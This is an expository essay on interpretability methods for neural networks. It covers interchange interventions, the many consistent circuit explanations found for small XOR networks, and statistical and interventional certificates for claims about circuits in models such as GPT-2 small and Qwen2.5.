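Two relu networks can compute |x| in different ways. The first, relu(x) + relu(−x), handles positive and negative inputs separately. The second, 2 relu(x) + relu(5 − x) − relu(x − 5) − 5, doubles the positive part of x and then subtracts x. Even if we proved that a network computes |x| for every x, we wouldn't know which of these methods it uses.

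We can tell the two networks apart with an interchange intervention, in which we run a network on a base input, overwrite some activations with those from a donor input, and record the output. For example, we can run both networks on x = 3 and replace the activation of the neuron relu(x) with its value on the donor input −2, which is 0. The network that separates the signs then outputs 0, and the one that doubles and subtracts outputs −3.

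"This network computes |x|" is a claim about the function, so it is true of the whole fibre, whereas "this network computes |x| by separating the signs" is a claim about one parameter setting. By Sevetlidis's criterion, we can establish the second claim from the function alone if we consider only networks with two relu neurons and no biases, because all of those that compute |x| separate the signs. If we also consider networks with more neurons and biases, we have to examine the network's internals.

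Rescaling a relu neuron doesn't change the effect of an interchange intervention on it. If we rescale the neuron by 10, its base and donor activations both become 10 times larger, and the outgoing weight cancels the factor. Rescaling does change the effect of setting the activation to a fixed number. For example, setting the first neuron to 1 adds 1 to the output of the original absolute-value network, but only 0.1 to the output of the rescaled one.

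### One network, thousands of explanations

Access to a network's internals doesn't guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations and test each one. An explanation consists of an algorithm, here an arrangement of logic gates, and the location of each gate in the network. Researchers may look for either part first.

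- *Place first.* They find a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that reproduces the network's outputs by itself, and then interpret each neuron in it as a gate. An interpretation is consistent if running the network and then translating activations into bits gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm.
- *Algorithm first.* They propose an algorithm and look for neurons that play the part of its intermediate variables. To test a placement, they make the same interchange in the algorithm and in the network and count how often the outputs agree.

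The main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR. Its inputs were 0 and 1 instead of ±1. Méloux and colleagues ran every circuit as a separate network, with all other neurons and connections deleted, and 85 circuits made no errors. These had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Starting from the algorithm instead, they tried only two formulas for XOR and found 159 placements that passed every interchange test, including some for each formula.

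Parameter symmetry doesn't cause this ambiguity, because all these explanations are of one network with fixed weights. Part of it comes from translating activations into bits. For example, XOR can be written as

relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2 relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

On the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, the first neuron gives 0, 1, 1 and 2. We can read it as an OR gate if we put the threshold between 0 and 1, or as an AND gate if we put it between 1 and 2. In this network the AND reading is inconsistent, because the second neuron is also an AND gate, and two AND gates can't distinguish 00 from 01. In a larger network, other neurons may distinguish these inputs, and then both readings can be consistent.

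The totals make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. A circuit with one harmless neuron added counts as a new circuit, so many of the 85 probably overlap heavily. Apart from noise, XOR also has only four inputs on which an explanation could fail. But the two formulas use different intermediate gates, and both passed perfectly, so some of the disagreement is real.

As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These medians leave out networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

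Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 error-free circuits in its last few layers alone. Each becomes a circuit for the whole network if the earlier layers are kept intact. They acknowledge that these networks are far from a language model, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

### When does an explanation have to be unique?

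On the poster for the same paper, Méloux and colleagues say that uniqueness may be unnecessary if we only want to predict or control a network, but that non-identifiability is a problem if interpretability is supposed to provide understanding.

The paper illustrates this with a dispute between researchers who wanted different things from an explanation. The dispute was over a method that searches for the directions in activation space that carry a variable. Makelov and colleagues objected that interventions along such directions can activate dormant pathways, and so misrepresent how the network works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations still allow prediction and manipulation.

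Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest circuit is enough to break ties between explanations, since it would mean dismissing an entirely different explanation only because it has one more node. They suggest stricter criteria that also account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out, or a combination of several tests.

We can also choose claims that don't require a unique explanation. For example, "some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer" is true whether there is one such set or fifty.

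### The price of a claim about mechanism

In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) work out which claims of this kind finite experiments can establish and how many trials they take. A mechanism θ determines the probability of every outcome of every experiment in a fixed set. A claim has the form F(θ) > c, where F(θ) is some quantity that depends on the mechanism. Like the running score for a candidate function, a certificate may stop after any trial and assert the claim. It asserts a false claim with probability at most α.

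Let w_a be the share of trials spent on experiment a, and let P_θ^a be the distribution of its outcomes under θ. The information distance is

D\*(θ) = max_w inf_θ′ Σ_a w_a KL(P_θ^a ‖ P_θ′^a),

where θ′ runs over the mechanisms that make the claim false, and the limits of such mechanisms. The KL divergence is the average evidence that one trial gives against θ′ when θ is true. For a given division of the trials, the infimum ("inf") finds the rival that is hardest to rule out. The maximum then picks the division that gives the most evidence against that rival.

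He and colleagues assume a finite menu, finitely many outcomes that all have positive probability, and probabilities that vary continuously with θ. They prove the following:

1. If D\* = 0, every certificate asserts the claim with probability at most α, however many trials it uses. It does no better on the true claim than it may do on a false one.
2. If D\* > 0, a certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs at least log(1/α)/D\* trials on average, where log is the natural logarithm.
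3. As α approaches zero, an experiment that adapts to its own results reaches this price without knowing the mechanism in advance.

The lower bound holds because we must certify the claim with probability 1 under θ and at most α under a rival θ′, and telling the two apart that reliably takes at least log(1/α) of evidence in total. However we divide the trials, the evidence against some rival grows by at most D\* per trial.

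The formula also reproduces the number of agreements needed to support a claim about a candidate function. Suppose the candidate never disagrees with the network and we claim that the disagreement rate is below 0.001. Then D\* is −log(0.999), and log(20)/D\* is 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995 draws.

For a claim about a success rate, the number of trials needed depends on the gap between the true rate and the threshold. If an intervention succeeds 95% of the time and we claim a rate above 90%, D\* is about 0.0167 and the bound at α = 0.05 is about 180 trials. If it succeeds 91% of the time, the gap is one fifth as large and the bound is about 5,230 trials, almost thirty times as many.

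### Two systems with the same input-output law

He and colleagues use integrated information, written φ, to show that D\* can be zero for behaviour. φ comes from a contested theory of consciousness and measures, roughly, how much a system's power to constrain its own past and next states falls when the system is cut into parts in the least damaging way. We can use φ as an example of a quantity that depends on mechanism without accepting the theory.

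They compare two systems of four noisy on-off units. In the recurrent system, each unit takes input from the other three and computes whether an odd number of them are on. The four units are correct with probabilities 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The other system is a chain in which the first unit is a fair coin and each later unit copies the one before it with probability about 0.697. The input is the state of unit 1. The output is the state, two steps later, of unit 1 in the recurrent system or unit 3 in the chain.

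If we write "off" as 1 and "on" as −1, the recurrent units multiply their inputs. A unit that is right with probability p multiplies the correct answer by a random sign with mean 2p − 1. The starting value of unit 1 affects all three other units, so it appears three times in the output's product, which is the same as appearing once. Every other starting value appears twice and cancels. The output is therefore the input times four random signs, whose product has mean

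0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155.

In the chain, the input passes through two copying steps. The random sign at each step has mean 0.394, and 0.394² is also about 0.155. Both outputs therefore equal the input 57.8% of the time, whatever the starting state.

The recurrent system and the chain give identical input-output data, but φ is 0.28 bits for the recurrent system and zero for the chain. The chain's first unit has no inputs, so cutting the connections into it loses nothing. If we claim that the recurrent system has positive φ, the chain is a rival that fits the same data and makes the claim false. So D\* = 0, and no number of these input-output trials can certify the claim. Recording one interior unit as well gives expected odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds in about four.

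"Behaviour" has a narrow meaning in this example, since the two systems match only at a delay of two steps. Reading the outputs at other delays would also tell them apart. He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network has a feed-forward twin with φ = 0 at any chosen delay, but with a different and larger twin for each delay.

Another of their examples resembles the rescaling of a ReLU neuron. A five-unit parity network has two unrecorded units and starts from a known state. Recordings of any length depend on the unrecorded units only through the product of their 2p − 1 values. The pairs (0.40, 0.80) and (0.50, 0.64) both have product 0.32, so no recording can distinguish them, but setting one of the two units by hand, even once, does.

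### Equal accuracy, different circuits

He and colleagues ask how many components of a trained network carry the answer. Let μ_S be the probability that an interchange on a set S of components makes the network give the donor's answer. The circuit size at threshold τ is the number of components in the smallest S with μ_S > τ.

A network's function doesn't determine its circuit size, which is the number of activations we have to replace to get the donor's output reliably. In the original absolute-value network, we have to replace both activations, so the circuit size is 2. If we split relu(x) into two neurons with outgoing weights of 0.5 each, the function stays the same but the circuit size becomes 3. Rescaling or reordering the neurons doesn't change the circuit size.

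He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units to track whether the number of ones in a binary sequence was odd or even. All 30 gave the right answer on all 64 sequences of length six. At τ = 0.9, the circuit size was 2 in ten networks, 3 in nineteen and 4 in one. These numbers are exact, because they computed μ_S for every subset of units and every combination of base, donor and continuation.

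They then studied GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed from each other only in their random seed. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the donor prompt repeats the other name. The components were attention heads, and they replaced the heads' outputs at the last token, before the output matrix W_O. A change of basis inside a head can't affect the result, because W_O cancels it. At τ = 0.9, GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the other five needed two.

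These sizes depend heavily on the threshold. The best set of three heads in GPT-2 small succeeded on 90.5% of prompt pairs, and the best pairs of heads in two of the other models succeeded on 90.7% and 90.5%. Raising τ from 0.90 to 0.91 would add a head in three of the six models, at least among the 14 candidate heads considered in each. In the second half of training, one model's circuit size at τ = 0.95 went from 2 to 3 and back to 2 as the success rate of its best pair of heads moved between 93.7% and 96.3%. These success rates suggest a much smaller change than the reorganisation that the circuit sizes seem to show.

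Researchers usually estimate success rates on a batch of prompts and infer the circuit size from those estimates. When He and colleagues tested this method on claims for which the best set's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, it led to the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The estimate for any single set is unbiased, but the highest of hundreds of noisy estimates is usually too high. The certificates produced no false claims in 3,600 simulated audits of the same models.

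### Why "some small circuit suffices" costs less than "no smaller one does"

To certify that some set of at most three heads suffices, we need to find only one such set, called a witness. We can therefore run nearly all our trials on the most promising set, and D\* is the KL divergence between that set's success rate and τ.

To certify that no pair of heads suffices, we have to rule out every pair, because a rival mechanism needs only one pair to reach the threshold. The number of trials required is therefore the sum of the trials required for each pair. For example, suppose four sets of heads have success rates of 0.75, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and we claim that all four rates are below 0.9. At α = 0.05, the sets require at least about 32, 10, 4 and 2 trials, so the claim requires at least about 48.

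Multiple testing also affects the two kinds of claim differently. Looking for a witness among K sets needs the same correction as searching many formulas for a candidate function, which adds log K to the evidence required. A large model can have 10²⁶ sets of the relevant size, so log K can be about 60, compared with 3 for log(20). He and colleagues avoid most of this increase by giving the j-th set that a search proposes a weight of 1/(j(j + 1)) and counting only evidence gathered after the proposal. The correction then depends on how early the search finds a good set, not on how many sets exist.

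Ruling out all sets needs no such correction. If the claim is false, some set reaches the threshold, and the certificate can be wrong only by rejecting that set. Testing other sets doesn't make that more likely. Most sets are also easy to reject. At τ = 0.9, two failures in a row are enough, because a set that reached the threshold would fail twice with probability at most 1%.

He and colleagues applied this to seven instruction-tuned language models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters and up to three tasks each. For each model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads, estimated their success rates in a pilot, and registered their claims with a predicted number of interventions before running the certificates on new prompts. They registered 224 claims and audited 223, because one required too many interventions. They certified 220 of the 223, after between 32 and 45,329 interventions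 each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted 80% interval for 89% of them, and every certified set passed its threshold on a separate validation sample.

All three failures were at τ = 0.98 in the smallest model. The sets tested most often there had success rates between 98.04% and 98.10%. Even at 98.10%, the lower bound is about 115,000 trials. The audits typically took three times as many trials as the bound, so the budget of 200,000 was too small.

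The costs for recalling a country's capital, at τ = 0.9, show the difference between the two kinds of claim:

| Qwen2.5 model | Circuit size | Showing that this many heads suffice | Ruling out all single heads | Ruling out all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3 | 100 | 800 | 114,148 |
| 1.5 billion | 2 | 132 | 800 | not needed |
| 3 billion | 3 | 100 | 1,152 | 331,456 |

All three models had at least 99.9% accuracy. Each certificate has a 5% error probability, so an exact size that rests on three certificates could be wrong with probability up to 15%. The intervention counts also exclude the search and the pilot, which together used about 8 million interventions, compared with 335,245 for all the certificates showing that some set suffices.

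### What "suffices" means

A set of heads that suffices in this sense doesn't necessarily do the task by itself. The rest of the model keeps running on the base prompt, and the test checks only whether the replaced heads can redirect the answer. In GPT-2 small, the smallest sufficient set consists of three of the four heads that earlier work had called "S-inhibition heads", which steer later heads away from one of the names. It leaves out the "name-mover" heads, which copy the answer to the output, because the S-inhibition heads determine which name they copy. These three heads would almost certainly fail Méloux and colleagues' test, which deletes everything outside the circuit.

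The intervention can also put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces, with some heads responding to one name and the rest to the other. A high success rate shows that the heads can control the answer in that state. Makelov and colleagues' worry about dormant pathways therefore applies here too.

These certificates, like those for a candidate function, are also relative to a distribution of prompts. The claims about completing names cover sentences made from twelve templates, and the model might use other heads if the task were phrased differently.

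### Certifying agreement about interventions

To predict what interventions will do, we don't need to know which explanation is right, as long as the remaining explanations make the same predictions. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) turn this into a procedure, which starts with candidate causal models that all fit the observations.

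1. Find the cheapest intervention on which two remaining candidates disagree.
2. Perform it on the real system and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
3. Repeat until no intervention up to a chosen cost R separates any remaining candidates.

If the true model was among the candidates and the results are exact, every remaining candidate correctly predicts the result of every allowed intervention up to cost R. The true model never predicts a wrong result, so it is never eliminated, and at the end every remaining candidate makes the same predictions as it does for these interventions. Unlike a sampling certificate, this certificate has no error probability.

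Observations alone can't give this guarantee, and adding more of the same kind doesn't help. If two candidates fit all the observations but differ by d in their predictions about interventions, any single prediction is at least d/2 away from one of theirs.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on images of three coloured digits. The first digit is a pointer that selects one of the other two, and the label records whether the selected digit is at least 5. In the observed images, large digits are reddish and small ones greenish, so a network could classify them by either shape or colour. Ordinary convolutional networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' outputs differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the time, because the networks had learned to use colour.

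For the audits, the researchers built networks that process each digit separately and summarise it in a single unit. The candidates differed in how that unit responds to shape and colour. An intervention could recolour a digit, at a cost equal to the change in hue, or replace it with a digit of the other size, at a cost of 1. For the 15 networks that the candidates were designed to describe, the procedure used an average of 13.6 interventions per image at R = 0.5. In all 1,728 runs where the truth was among the candidates, every certificate was correct to within 0.05 in output probability.

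In three further networks, a separate part of the network read the pointer digit, so changing the pointer's summary unit had no effect, although every candidate predicted that it would. When interventions only edited images, the certificates were still correct, because some candidates matched these networks' behaviour. When Khanzadeh and colleagues also allowed interventions on the pointer's unit and set R to 1, 97% of the runs ended with a void certificate, meaning one whose guarantee was false. The procedure performs only interventions on which candidates disagree, and the candidates all agreed about this unit, so it never tested the assumption they shared.

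The circuit certificates of He and colleagues are less exposed to this problem. If their search produces only poor sets of heads, they cannot certify the claim, but the error probability stays the same. Their results about φ, however, depend on a model of the system. In one simulation, they ignored the sensor errors that flipped some of the recorded bits, and their 95% intervals contained the true φ in only 31 of 256 datasets.

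Khanzadeh and colleagues recommend testing the surviving candidates' predictions on random interventions, including those where the candidates agree. Twenty such tests exposed 69% of the void certificates. This is the same method as counting agreements with a candidate function. So if all twenty predictions are right, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the candidates are wrong about fewer than 14% of the allowed interventions.
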